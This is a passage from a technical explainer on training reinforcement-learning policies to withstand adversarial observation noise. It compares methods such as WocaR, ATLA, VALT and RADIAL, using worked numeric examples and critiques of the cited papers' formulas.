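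Liang and colleagues checked their critic on two simulated robots, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. Over the course of training, they compared its estimates with the reward under PA-AD, their strongest attack. The estimates and the reward followed the same trend, but on different scales because the algorithm had normalised the rewards. The shared trend suggests that the critic's estimates rise as a policy becomes more robust, but it does not show that they are below the worst-case value.

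Even if the estimate and the return under PA-AD were on the same scale, comparing them could not confirm that the estimate is a lower bound on the worst-case value. The expected return under PA-AD is at least as high as the worst-case value, so an estimate below that return could still be above the worst case. An estimate above the expected return under PA-AD would prove that the bound had failed.

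*Policy Optimization with Robustness Certificates*, by Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, presents CAROL, a method that aims for a machine-checkable guarantee. CAROL learns a model of the environment and combines it with abstract interpretation to produce a certificate of robustness along with the policy. Abstract interpretation is the general technique of calculating with sets of possible values, and interval propagation is one form of it. CAROL does not rely on a fitted worst-case critic, but it needs a model of the environment's dynamics, which WocaR does not learn.

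### Two accounts of how WocaR computes the limits

The set must contain every reachable action, but Liang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how they met this requirement. Their pseudocode for PPO uses interval propagation, and an appendix describes the tighter combination from auto_LiRPA. Either method gives a large enough set. When describing the PPO experiments, however, they say they computed the limits with projected gradient descent (PGD).

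PGD searches for an observation that pushes the policy's action as far as possible in one direction. It takes a gradient step, moves the observation back into the box if the step took it outside, and repeats. Every action PGD finds is reachable, because an observation in the box produced it, but PGD may miss the most extreme actions.

For the function 2x − y, PGD finds the exact limits, 0.5 and 1.1, because the gradient points towards the correct corner of the box from everywhere. Suppose a more complicated network has the same true limits, but PGD stops at 0.55 and 1.0. With the critic from the earlier example, the lowest prediction in this smaller interval is 12 − 10 × 1.0 = 2, whereas the true minimum is 1. The target becomes 2.8, which is 0.9 too high.

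With a single action component, the set that PGD finds can be too small but never too large, so the estimate can be too high. With several components, a box drawn around the extremes that PGD found may both leave out some reachable actions and include impossible combinations. In either case, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

The description of the experiments may simply swap two kinds of method. The same sentence assigns convex relaxation to the action-stability penalty, a training term that penalises differences between the actions chosen on true and false observations. The pseudocode instead uses a gradient-based search for that penalty and interval propagation for the limits.

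Later papers support this reading. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* computes limits on the policy first, then uses PGD to find the worst action between them. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes WocaR as convex relaxation followed by gradient iterations. PGD would then affect how exactly the minimum is found but not the size of the action set. However, these descriptions come from other researchers and don't establish which method produced the 2022 results. Anyone who relies on the guarantee would need to check the released code.

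### Training a real attacker: ATLA and PA-ATLA

The worst-case critic avoids training an attacker. The more direct approach is to train one and measure how much damage it does. ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, does this throughout training:

1. Hold the policy fixed and train the attacker by reinforcement learning to lower the policy's return.
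2. Hold the attacker fixed and train the policy on the observations that the attacker produces.
3. Return to the first step, since the attacker is now out of date.

PA-ATLA, from Sun and colleagues, follows the same schedule with their PA-AD attacker.

The attacker and the policy each need fresh runs in the environment. PPO learns from experience the current policy has just collected, and once the policy changes, the attacker's old runs no longer show what effect its false observations would have. Nakanishi and colleagues therefore say that alternating between training the two doubles the number of samples.

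Liang and colleagues ran the methods on the same type of graphics card and recorded environment steps and training time. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot.

| Method | Steps on Hopper (millions) | Hours on Hopper | Steps on Ant (millions) | Hours on Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 5.0 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| PA-ATLA | 5.0 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 12.3 |
| WocaR | 2.0 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 8.7 |

The saving is large on Hopper and smaller on Ant. Plain PPO also trained for 10 million steps on Ant, so alternating training needed no more steps there than unprotected training. The accompanying text gives lower times for Ant, 4 hours for WocaR and at least 7 for the ATLA methods, so the exact hours are uncertain, but WocaR is faster in both versions.

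A learned attacker may miss the strongest attack, so its estimate is above the worst-case value, while an exact worst-case critic with complete action sets would give an estimate below it. Together, the two could show how uncertain the estimate is, provided they are converted to the same reward scale and the critic meets the conditions above.

The goal of training the policy and the attacker in turn is an equilibrium in which neither can improve while the other stays the same. Training each against the latest version of the other may not reach such an equilibrium. The policy may learn to resist the current attack but become vulnerable to an earlier one, which the attacker then uses again.

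### A virtual attacker: VALT

Nakanishi and colleagues wanted the benefit of an attacker without the extra runs. Their method, VALT (virtual alternative training), calculates the attacker from the policy's own critic. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which is off-policy, so it can learn from stored experience collected by earlier versions of the policy.

ATLA is hard to combine with an off-policy algorithm, because its attacker learns from runs of the current policy, which the algorithm keeps changing. A critic that scores actions in true states can reuse old experience more easily, because a record of what the environment did after action a in state s stays valid whichever policy chose the action. The algorithm needs the current policy only to work out what would happen in the next state.

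VALT uses a simple relation between two critics. One critic scores the policy's actions, and the other would score the attacker's false observations. Reporting ŝ in true state s has no effect except to make the policy draw its action from π(· | ŝ). The attacker also receives the negative of the policy's reward. Its value for reporting ŝ is therefore the negative of the average value of the resulting actions:

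$$Q_{\text{att}}(s,\hat{s}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Suppose the agent is on the narrow path, where keeping straight is worth 10 and swerving is worth −100. One allowed observation makes the policy keep straight with certainty. Another makes it swerve with probability 0.3, so the average value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23. The attacker's value is the negative of the agent's, so the two observations are worth −10 and 23 to the attacker, and it chooses the second. The algorithm gets both numbers from the policy's critic, without training another network to score observations.

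The relation also holds for the future, which is why it helps with long-term attacks. The attacker's Bellman equation contains its immediate reward plus γ times the best value that it can get in the next state. If we replace Q_att by the expression above and multiply both sides by −1, the attacker's maximum becomes a minimum. What remains is satisfied by any Q for which

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{\hat{s}' \in B(s')} \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s}')}\,Q(s',a')\Big]$$

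Solving the policy's equation therefore also solves the attacker's. Nakanishi and colleagues call this symmetric policy evaluation. They prove that if the policy's operator is a contraction, so is the attacker's, and that the two converge to values equal in size and opposite in sign.

Like Zhang and colleagues' operator for random policies, this equation takes its minimum over observations, so unlike WocaR, VALT does not need a deterministic policy. It also does not have to compute a set of reachable actions, but it must search for the worst observation and may not find it.

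Nakanishi and colleagues make this search easier by replacing the strict attacker with a soft one. The soft attacker chooses a probability distribution ν over false observations to minimise the policy's return plus a penalty, which is α times the divergence between ν and a reference distribution p, such as the uniform distribution over the box. SAC's usual bonus for random actions adds another term to this objective. The reference gives no probability to observations outside the box, and the method requires the same of ν.

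Their definition allows a whole family of divergences. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common member of the family, the soft attacker has a closed form. If g(ŝ) is the average action value under observation ŝ, the attacker's probability for ŝ and the resulting soft minimum are

$$\nu(\hat{s}\mid s) \propto p(\hat{s}\mid s)\,e^{-g(\hat{s})/\alpha}, \qquad g_{\text{soft}} = -\alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}\sim p}\big[e^{-g(\hat{s})/\alpha}\big]$$

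In the narrow-path example, suppose the two observations are equally likely under p and have values of 10 and −23. If α is 10, the attacker chooses the observation with value −23 about 96 per cent of the time, and the soft minimum is about −16.4. If α is 100, the soft minimum is about −7.9, close to the plain average of −6.5. As α approaches 0, the soft minimum approaches the strict minimum of −23.

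The parameter α thus sets where the attacker lies between random noise and the worst case. Because the penalty is never negative, it can only raise the minimum, so the soft value is at or above the worst-case value, apart from the effect of SAC's bonus. VALT therefore lacks convex relaxation's assurance that any error is an underestimate. However, a designer can adjust its attacker towards the noise expected in use, and it needs no extra environment steps.

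### A formula from the critic's gradient

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) replace the search with a formula that needs one gradient of the critic. They developed it for small drones whose reported positions may be wrong.

Let V be the critic for states, S the true state and κᵢ the largest possible error in component i of the observation. For a small error δ, the critic's value is approximately

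$$V(S+\delta) \approx V(S) + \sum_i \frac{\partial V}{\partial S_i}\,\delta_i$$

Each error appears in only one term of the sum, so we can choose it without considering the others. If the gradient in component i is positive, the lowest value comes from δᵢ = −κᵢ. If the gradient is negative, it comes from δᵢ = +κᵢ. In both cases the term equals −κᵢ times the absolute gradient, which gives

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\kappa_i} V(S+\delta) \approx V(S) - \sum_i \kappa_i \left|\frac{\partial V}{\partial S_i}\right|$$

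Suppose the value is 10, the gradient is (3, −1) and the error bounds are (0.1, 0.2). The attacker lowers the first component by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.2. The estimate is 10 − (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) = 9.5.

The formula ignores the critic's curvature. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the estimate differs from the true minimum by at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_i \kappa_i^2$$

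In the example, the squared error bounds add up to 0.05. With L = 4, the true minimum is between 9.4 and 9.6. Doubling both error bounds would make the possible error four times as large.

Critics built from relu-like functions have no finite L, because their gradient jumps between linear pieces. Zongo and colleagues use such a critic and replace the bound with G times the square root of the sum of squared error bounds, where G is the largest difference between the gradient at S and the gradient anywhere in the box. If the whole box lies within one linear piece, G is 0 and the formula is exact. If G is 1 in the example, the possible error is about 0.22. For a fixed G, this bound grows in proportion to the error bounds rather than to their square.

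The formula approximates the lowest value the critic gives to any false observation. This minimum can be above or below the worst-case value because the critic treats the observation as true, so even a very good approximation can be a poor measure of how much reward a misled policy would lose. Zongo and colleagues' training objective also assumes that a false observation occurs with probability R. With R = 0.2, the value of the next state in the example would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9.5 = 9.9.

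During training, the formula is used to generate attacks. With probability R, the policy has to act on a false observation that the formula produces, while the simulator calculates the reward from the true state. The returns therefore include the reward actually lost to this attack, but not to any other. The attack uses a critic that Zongo and colleagues trained on correct observations and then froze, so that the attack would not change along with the policy.

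The same expansion would estimate the right quantity if the worst-case critic took the true state as input and scored the action the policy chooses from a false observation. In the example at the start of this section, the policy's action was 2x − y and the critic's prediction was 12 − 10a. As a function of the observed x and y, the prediction is 12 − 20x + 10y. Its value at the true state is 4 and its gradient is (−20, 10). With errors of up to 0.1, the formula gives 4 − (0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 10) = 1, which matches the exact minimum found earlier because both functions are linear. With a curved policy or critic, the estimate could again be too high, so the formula would replace the 50 gradient steps but would not provide the guarantee that convex relaxation gives.

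## How the worst-case value enters PPO

Ordinary PPO makes an action more probable when its advantage is positive. WocaR-PPO first adds a multiple of the action's worst-case value to the advantage. An action that does slightly better than average on correct observations can then become less probable if it leads to a state where an attacker could do great damage.

### One round of training

On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, Liang and colleagues train for 2 million steps, in 976 rounds of about 2,050 steps. Each round goes as follows:

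1. Run the current policy on correct observations, and record every state, action, reward and next state.
2. Add up the discounted rewards that followed each step. Subtract the ordinary critic's prediction for the state to get the advantage.
3. Fit the ordinary critic to the same sums by reducing its squared error.
4. Update the worst-case critic on the same records, using the worst reachable action in each next state.
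5. Compute the worst-case action value of each recorded action, multiply it by a weight w, and add the result to the advantage.
6. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective, using the totals from step 5 in place of the advantages. The same update includes the action-stability penalty.

The method uses false observations only in step 4 and in the penalty. Neither needs a new run, so a round takes no more environment steps than a round of ordinary PPO.

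### The policy objective

Call the total from step 5 the training signal:

$$S_t = \hat{A}_t + w\,Q_{\text{wc}}(s_t, a_t)$$

The update then minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \min\big(\rho_t S_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{clip}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{clip}})\,S_t\big) + \lambda P(\theta)$$

where P is the action-stability penalty and λ is its weight. The first term needs its minus sign because training should raise the clipped objective and lower the penalty. The algorithm that Liang and colleagues printed minimises both without the minus sign. Taken literally, it would make good actions less probable, and the robot on the ledge would learn to turn. This looks like a misprint, since *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* and Andam and colleagues both restate the worst-case term with the minus sign.

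The general aim, before any adaptation to PPO, is to raise the average worst-case action value over the new policy's choices. The batch holds actions that the old policy chose, and the probability ratio corrects for this:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a)$$

Both restatements also clip the advantage and the worst-case value separately before adding them, whereas Liang and colleagues add them first and clip the total. The results are the same when the two parts have the same sign. Suppose the advantage is −1 and the weighted worst-case value is +2. The total is +1, so both versions first make the action more probable. Once the ratio passes 1.2, Liang and colleagues' objective becomes flat. With separate clipping, only the worst-case part becomes flat, and the advantage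 part still pushes the probability down. Separate clipping therefore limits the change more firmly when the two parts have opposite signs.

### The objective on the two paths

In the two-path example, suppose the agent currently takes each path with probability 0.5. The natural values are 9 and 8, so the average is 8.5. With w = 0.8, the signals are:

| | Narrow path | Wide path |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.5 | −0.5 |
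| Worst-case action value | −90 | 3.5 |
| Training signal | 0.5 + 0.8 × (−90) = −71.5 | −0.5 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.3 |

Ordinary PPO would move the probability of taking the narrow path to about 60%, while WocaR-PPO moves it to about 40%. The narrow path's signal exceeds the wide path's by 1 − 93.5w, so the preference switches to the wide path when w exceeds about 0.011, the same weight as before.

The worst-case term makes the agent avoid the narrow path but doesn't make it less likely to swerve there. During the policy update, the worst-case action values are constants that multiply the action probabilities the policy computes from correct observations. The policy already keeps straight on the narrow path when its observation is correct, so the term has nothing to fix there. It also doesn't directly change what the policy does on the false observation that causes the swerve.

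### Why the radius and the weight start small

Liang and colleagues increase both the perturbation radius and the weight w during training. The weight rises linearly from 0 to 0.8 on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On Ant, which has 111 numbers in each observation, it rises exponentially from 0 to 0.5.

A new policy network can react strongly to small changes in its input, so at the full radius the reachable actions may include nearly every action. The worst-case critic would then learn from the value of the worst one, which gives little guidance on how to act. With a small radius, the reachable actions stay close to the policy's usual action, so the critic starts by learning values close to the natural ones. Each increase in the radius then requires the critic to adjust to a slightly stronger attacker.

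*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* gives a related reason for starting with a small radius in its own method. The small radius keeps the attacked policy close to the ordinary one early on. Training then makes the policy less sensitive to its input, so the two policies stay closer together when the radius reaches full size.

The weight needs to start small and increase slowly because the worst-case critic's first predictions are arbitrary, and their errors would directly affect the policy's training signal. Even accurate predictions could mislead early on, since they describe a policy that has not yet learned the task. Noisy observations may do little harm to a body that can't yet run and is standing still, so a large weight could keep it standing still.

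Other researchers timed the increase differently. Andam and colleagues raised the radius from zero to its full size over the first 75 per cent of training when they ran WocaR. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* used 2.5 million steps of ordinary PPO on a set of video games, followed by 22.5 million steps of robust training. The radius started at 10⁻¹⁰, grew exponentially and then linearly, and levelled off at 1/255. Andam and colleagues' own algorithms, which adjust the weight automatically, trained stably at the full radius from the start, so not every method needs a gradual increase.

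A slow start can also have a drawback. Suppose no false observation causes a swerve on the narrow path until the radius reaches half its final size. Until then, the narrow path has both the higher worst-case value and the higher natural value, so the policy learns to take it and must unlearn that choice during the rest of training.

### Action value or worst-case advantage

PPO normally uses advantages, but WocaR-PPO adds an action value to them. The two kinds of number have different scales. An advantage compares actions in one state, while an action value also includes how good the state is. Andam and colleagues restate the worst-case term with the worst-case advantage:

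$$A_{\text{wc}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a) - V_{\text{wc}}(s)$$

They show that, on average and without clipping, this replacement leaves the gradient unchanged. The reason is that V_wc(s), calculated for the old policy, is the same number for every action. The new policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the extra part of the objective is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,V_{\text{wc}}(s) = V_{\text{wc}}(s)$$

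This does not depend on the weights θ, so its gradient is zero.

On a single sample, the choice can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose a recorded action has an advantage of 1, a worst-case action value of 50 and a worst-case advantage of −2. With w = 0.8, the two possible signals are

$$1 + 0.8 \times 50 = 41 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 + 0.8 \times (-2) = -0.6$$

The first makes the action more probable and the second makes it less probable, until clipping stops the change at a ratio of 1.2 or 0.8, respectively.

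The averages agree because the other actions in the state have large signals too. If the policy chooses between this action and one other with probability 0.5 each, whatever it observes, the worst-case value of the state is the average of the two action values.

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 1 | −1 |
| Worst-case action value | 50 | 54 |
| Worst-case advantage | −2 | 2 |
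| Signal using the action value | 41 | 42.2 |
| Signal using the worst-case advantage | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The second action's signal is higher by 1.2 in both forms, so both favour it on average. But in a continuous task, a batch usually contains only one action per state, because states rarely repeat. If training moves the policy as far as clipping allows, the form with action values raises the probability of whichever action the batch contains to 0.6. Over many batches these increases cancel out, and the preference for the second action disappears. The form with worst-case advantages raises the second action's probability to 0.6 whichever action the batch contains.

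Schulman and colleagues point out that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at a ratio of 1. The first gradient step on each batch is therefore the same on average with worst-case action values as with worst-case advantages, but it is much noisier with action values. In the example, the true slope with respect to the first action's probability is −1.2, but a single sample gives an estimate of either 82 or −84.4. Reducing the noise to the size of the true slope would take about 4,800 independent samples, more than twice the number of steps in a round. With worst-case advantages, either sample gives exactly −1.2.

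The worst-case advantage is not perfectly centred either. Andam and colleagues show that it averages zero over the actions the policy takes under attack. Its average is usually positive over the actions the policy takes on correct observations. For example, on the narrow path the state's worst-case value is −100 and keeping straight is worth 10, so the worst-case advantage of keeping straight is 110. Subtracting the average worst-case action value over the actions the policy takes on correct observations would centre the signal without changing the average gradient, for the same reason as before.

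#### What reward normalisation changes

Liang and colleagues normalise the rewards. Dividing every reward by 50, for example, would also divide both signals by 50, giving 0.82 and −0.012, which still have opposite signs.

Many PPO programs also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. If the advantage in the example stayed at 1 while the worst-case quantities became 1 and −0.04, the signals would be 1.8 and about 0.97. Both would make the action more probable, but only because the worst-case term had become 50 times weaker relative to the advantage. The same weight of 0.8 can therefore have very different effects in two programs. The pseudocode for WocaR-PPO shows no rescaling of the worst-case action value.

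Division also doesn't remove a constant bonus. Some walking tasks reward the robot for every step it stays upright, and with γ = 0.99 a bonus of 1 per step can add up to 100 to every action value. Suppose both paths in the earlier example give an extra 100, and the policy already takes the narrow path with probability 0.99. The worst-case action values are now 10 for the narrow path and 103.5 for the other. Nearly every sample is of the narrow path, and its signal is 0.01 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.01, so these samples push the policy further towards the dangerous path.

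The rare samples of the wide path have a much larger signal (about 82), but clipping makes their term flat once the path's probability has risen by 20 per cent. If every batch moves the policy to that limit, the wide path needs 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to more than 0.5. With the worst-case advantage, the narrow path's signal is about −0.74, and its probability can fall by 20 per cent per batch, which takes it below 0.5 after four batches. Real networks share weights between states, so the counts would differ, but the delay comes from a bonus that has no bearing on which path is better.

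These calculations show why the worst-case advantage is the safer choice, but they do not measure how much it improves trained policies. Andam and colleagues' RaC-Mono uses it but also adjusts its weight during training, so comparing RaC-Mono with WocaR does not isolate the advantage's effect.

### The DQN and A2C versions

DQN, or deep Q-network, learns action values and takes the action with the highest one. WocaR-DQN trains three such networks: one for natural values, one for worst-case values and a "robust" one that chooses the actions. The robust network's target is the reward plus γ times the highest value of (1 − w)Q + wQ_wc in the next state. Liang and colleagues keep w at 0 for the first 2 million steps, then raise it exponentially to 0.5 over the next 4 million. Their printed formula attaches w to the natural value instead, which would start training on worst-case values alone,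 but the two versions agree once w reaches 0.5. The mixture is then 5.75 for the wide path and −40.5 for the other, so WocaR-DQN chooses the wide path. A bonus of 100 on both paths would raise both totals by 100 and leave their order unchanged, so WocaR-DQN avoids the problem that constant bonuses cause in PPO. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* reports that WocaR-DQN's training is occasionally unstable, and suggests inaccurate worst-case estimates, loose network bounds and a batch size of only 16 as possible causes.

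A2C, or advantage actor-critic, is a simpler relative of PPO that adjusts log-probabilities in proportion to advantages, without a ratio or clipping. WocaR-A2C trains the same worst-case critic as WocaR-PPO. The printed update adds the worst-case action value of the recorded action as a separate term that isn't multiplied by any policy probability. That term does not depend on the policy's weights, so it could not change the policy. The intended update presumably multiplies the log-probability by the sum Â + wQ_wc. Because A2C doesn't clip, replacing the worst-case action value with the worst-case advantage in that update would leave the average gradient unchanged and affect only its noise.

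### Training cost

Liang and colleagues claim that WocaR-PPO needs about half as many steps as training with a learned attacker on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and three quarters as many on Ant. However, they write in their implementation notes that they trained WocaR-PPO for as many steps as plain PPO on every task, which would remove the saving on Ant.

The extra computation is easier to judge against a method that doesn't train an attacker either. Both studies timed the action-stability penalty on its own over 2 million steps:

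| Method | Hours on Hopper, Liang and colleagues | Hours per run, Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Action-stability penalty alone | 3.0 | 2.19 |
| Worst-case term alone | not reported | 2.49 |
| Both | 2.3 | 2.76 |

In the 2022 figures, the combined method is faster than the penalty alone, although it trains an additional network. Differences in how the programs computed the penalty may explain this. Andam and colleagues gave every method the same policy network and number of steps, so their times are a better guide to the added training time. Training took 14 per cent longer with the worst-case term alone than with the penalty alone, and 26 per cent longer with both. On Atari games, Liang and colleagues report about 18 hours for WocaR-DQN, against 35 for DQN with the stability penalty and 17 for RADIAL, the method from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*.

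These times exclude the search for good settings. The worst-case critic has its own learning rate and a setting for how quickly its target copy follows it. If Andam and colleagues tried every combination they list, and varied each learning rate separately, WocaR had 324 combinations and the stability penalty had 72. At one run per combination, the search would take about 810 hours for WocaR and 160 for the stability penalty, a much larger difference than for a single run.

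*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* proposes Advis, a method that does not use the extra critic. For each recorded action, Advis uses bounds on the policy network to estimate the action's probability under attack, choosing a low estimate if the action's advantage is positive and a high one if it is negative. It divides this estimate by the action's probability under the old policy, multiplies these ratios along the run, and uses the product to reweight the recorded return. The product can become very small or very large. For example, 50 ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 0.005, and 50 ratios of 1.1 to about 117. Advis therefore works with short stretches of a run and can cap the weights.

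Advis needs one fewer network than the worst-case critic approach, but it represents a weaker attacker. It uses natural advantages to decide which actions an attacker would encourage, so, like the myopic attacker, it fails to account for the danger of the narrow path.

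## Why actions must also stay stable under noise

The worst-case term steers the agent away from the narrow path but does not directly stop a false observation from making it swerve there. WocaR therefore also uses the action-stability penalty.

### Dangerous routes and unstable networks

Liang and colleagues illustrate the need for both terms with an agent that can walk home by two routes, one of which passes close to a bomb. A small change of direction near the bomb can be disastrous, as it can on the narrow path.

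The damage from an attack depends on the environment, where some wrong actions lose far more reward than others, and on the network, whose output may change sharply when its input changes slightly. The worst-case term mainly addresses the environment, since it steers the policy toward routes where mistakes lose less reward, while the action-stability penalty makes the network's mistakes smaller or rarer.

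Training can make the agent's actions more stable under noise or lead it to take a safer route, but sometimes only one of these can help. If the narrow path is the only way home, the worst-case value can rise only if the agent stops swerving in response to false observations. At a sharp bend beside a drop, the right action depends on exactly where the agent is. A policy that ignored small changes in position would miss the bend even with correct observations, so taking another route protects the agent better.

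Stability is also of little use without reward. An attacker could not reduce the reward of a robot that turned off the ledge whatever it observed, but that robot would earn no reward anyway. Liang and colleagues describe their aim using the region of values that a policy can have across all possible attackers. The penalty shrinks this region, and the worst-case term raises its lowest corner.

### The action-stability penalty

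Zhang and colleagues introduced the penalty in 2020 as part of SA-PPO, a "state-adversarial" version of PPO. For each state in the batch, SA-PPO searches for the allowed observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, and penalises that change.

The theory measures the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. If the agent keeps straight with probability 0.9 on the correct observation and 0.6 on a false one, the distance is 0.3.

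This distance is hard to compute for most continuous distributions, so Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. Half the divergence, under a square root, is never smaller than the total variation distance. For normal distributions whose spread does not depend on the observation, the penalty becomes

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\ \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\ \sum_i \frac{\big(\mu_i(\hat{s})-\mu_i(s)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

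where μᵢ is the mean of action component i and σᵢ is its standard deviation.

For the policy with mean 2x − y and a perturbation radius of 0.1, a false observation can move the mean by up to 0.3. With a shift of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is 0.3² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.18. The total variation distance is therefore at most √(0.18/2) = 0.3, and its actual value is about 0.24.

Finding the maximum inside the penalty takes some care. The change in the mean is zero at the correct observation, which is its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero too. Plain gradient ascent from that point would never move. Zhang and colleagues tried two solutions:

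- **Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics** adds random noise to each gradient step, which moves the search off its starting point. It finds an observation that an attacker could really use, but may miss the most harmful one.
- **Convex relaxation** computes an upper limit on the change. If training pushes this limit down to 0.05, the true maximum cannot be above 0.05. Loose limits can make the algorithm penalise changes that no attacker could cause.

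The MAD attack maximises the same quantity that training penalises, so a test with MAD measures roughly what the penalty has already reduced. An attack that takes reward into account is a harder test.

DQN needs a different formula because it always takes the action with the highest score, so the distance between two choices is either 0 or 1, which provides no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues instead take the action DQN would choose without noise and penalise the largest amount by which another action's score could exceed its score under noise. The penalty stops falling once that action leads by a small margin under every allowed observation.

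None of these formulas contains the reward, so a given change in the action probabilities adds as much to the penalty on the wide path as on the narrow one, even though the mistake loses far more reward on the narrow path.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Liang and colleagues address this by multiplying each state's penalty by a state-importance weight:

$$w(s) = \max_{a} Q(s,a) - \min_{a} Q(s,a)$$

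On the narrow path, keeping straight is worth 10 and swerving is worth −100, so the weight is the difference, 110. On the wide path, keeping straight is worth 10 and swerving is worth 5, so the weight is 5. The same instability therefore counts 22 times as much on the narrow path.

To see whether the weight picks out important moments, Liang and colleagues trained a DQN on the video game Pong. From many sampled states, they show the two with the highest and lowest weights. In the highest-weight state, the ball is close to the agent's paddle, so a wrong move could lose the point. In the lowest-weight state, every action leads to about the same future reward. These examples make the idea plausible but don't measure how often the weight is right.

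PPO has no network for natural action values, so WocaR-PPO replaces the formula with one that uses the critics it already has:

$$w_{\text{PPO}}(s) = V(s) - \min_{a} Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a)$$

Once the agent is on either path and keeps straight by default, the PPO formula gives the same weights as the general one, 110 and 5. The formulas differ earlier, when the agent chooses between the paths. There the general formula gives only 9 − 8 = 1, because natural values ignore any later attack. For an agent that prefers the wide path, the PPO formula gives 8 − (−90) = 98. It therefore protects that choice much more strongly, which is sensible if an attacker could mislead the agent there.

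The PPO formula can also give a high weight to a state where no choice matters. Suppose a corridor leads to the narrow path whatever the agent does. The general weight there is 0, but the PPO weight is 0.9 × 9 − 0.9 × (−90) = 89.1, so training would prioritise stabilising actions that have no effect.

In the PPO version, separately trained networks supply the two numbers used to compute the weight, so errors could make the weight negative, and the penalty would then encourage instability. The pseudocode has no step to prevent this. It also applies the weight twice, once inside the penalty and once in front of it, whereas the general definition applies it only once. Applying it twice would square it, turning the ratio of 22 into 484.

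### RADIAL: PPO's loss at the least favourable probabilities

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* builds the cost of mistakes into the loss in another way. Its method, RADIAL, minimises a weighted average of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss. For PPO, the adversarial loss is the usual clipped loss with a pessimistic probability for each recorded action:

- If the action's advantage is positive or zero, RADIAL uses a lower limit on the probability the action could have under any allowed observation.
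- If the advantage is negative, RADIAL uses an upper limit.

In the example with mean 2x − y, an allowed observation can put the mean anywhere from 0.5 to 1.1. Suppose the recorded action is 1.0 and its advantage is positive. The action is least likely when the mean is 0.5, where its probability density is 0.66 times the density on the correct observation. RADIAL therefore starts the update with a probability ratio of 0.66, whereas ordinary PPO would start with 1. If the advantage were negative, RADIAL would use the mean that makes the action most likely, which is 1.0 and gives a ratio of about 1.08.

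PPO's loss never falls when a good action becomes less likely or a bad one more likely. The adversarial loss is therefore at least as high as the ordinary loss under any allowed observation, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the loss under attack. This bound can be too high, because RADIAL chooses the worst observation separately for each action, while an attacker can report only one observation at a time. For example, if actions 0.6 and 1.0 are both good in the same state, RADIAL uses a mean of 1.1 for action 0.6 and a mean of 0.5 for action 1.0.

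RADIAL weights mistakes by their advantages, so worse mistakes count more, but the batch may contain few examples of them. Suppose the agent on the narrow path keeps straight with probability 0.999 on correct observations, and an attacker can reduce this to 0.5. Swerving has an advantage of about −110. Only one sample in 1,000 contains a swerve, and its ratio is 0.5/0.001 = 500, so it adds about 55,000 to the total loss. PPO's clipping does not limit this, since the minimum in the objective selects the unclipped term. The other 999 samples contribute almost nothing. The action-stability penalty applies every time the agent visits the state, even if no swerve was sampled, which is one practical reason to use it together with RADIAL.

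The worst-case term is still needed with RADIAL, because RADIAL calculates advantages as if later observations will be correct. At the first choice, it still favours the narrow path, which has the higher natural value. For DQN, RADIAL penalises overlap between the ranges of possible scores for different actions. It multiplies each overlap by the difference in value between the actions, so switching between equally good actions adds no penalty.

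### Three upper bounds on the robustness gap

Andam and colleagues relate these methods through the robustness gap, the natural return minus the worst-case return. The formulas below use this notation:

- G is the robustness gap.
- D(s) is the largest total variation distance that an allowed observation can cause in state s.
- D̄ is the average of D(s) over the states the policy visits on correct observations, with later visits discounted.
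- R_max and A_max are the largest absolute reward and the largest absolute advantage.
- π_wc gives the policy's action probabilities when the strongest attacker chooses its observations.

The first bound uses only the action-stability term:

$$G \le \alpha \bar{D}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

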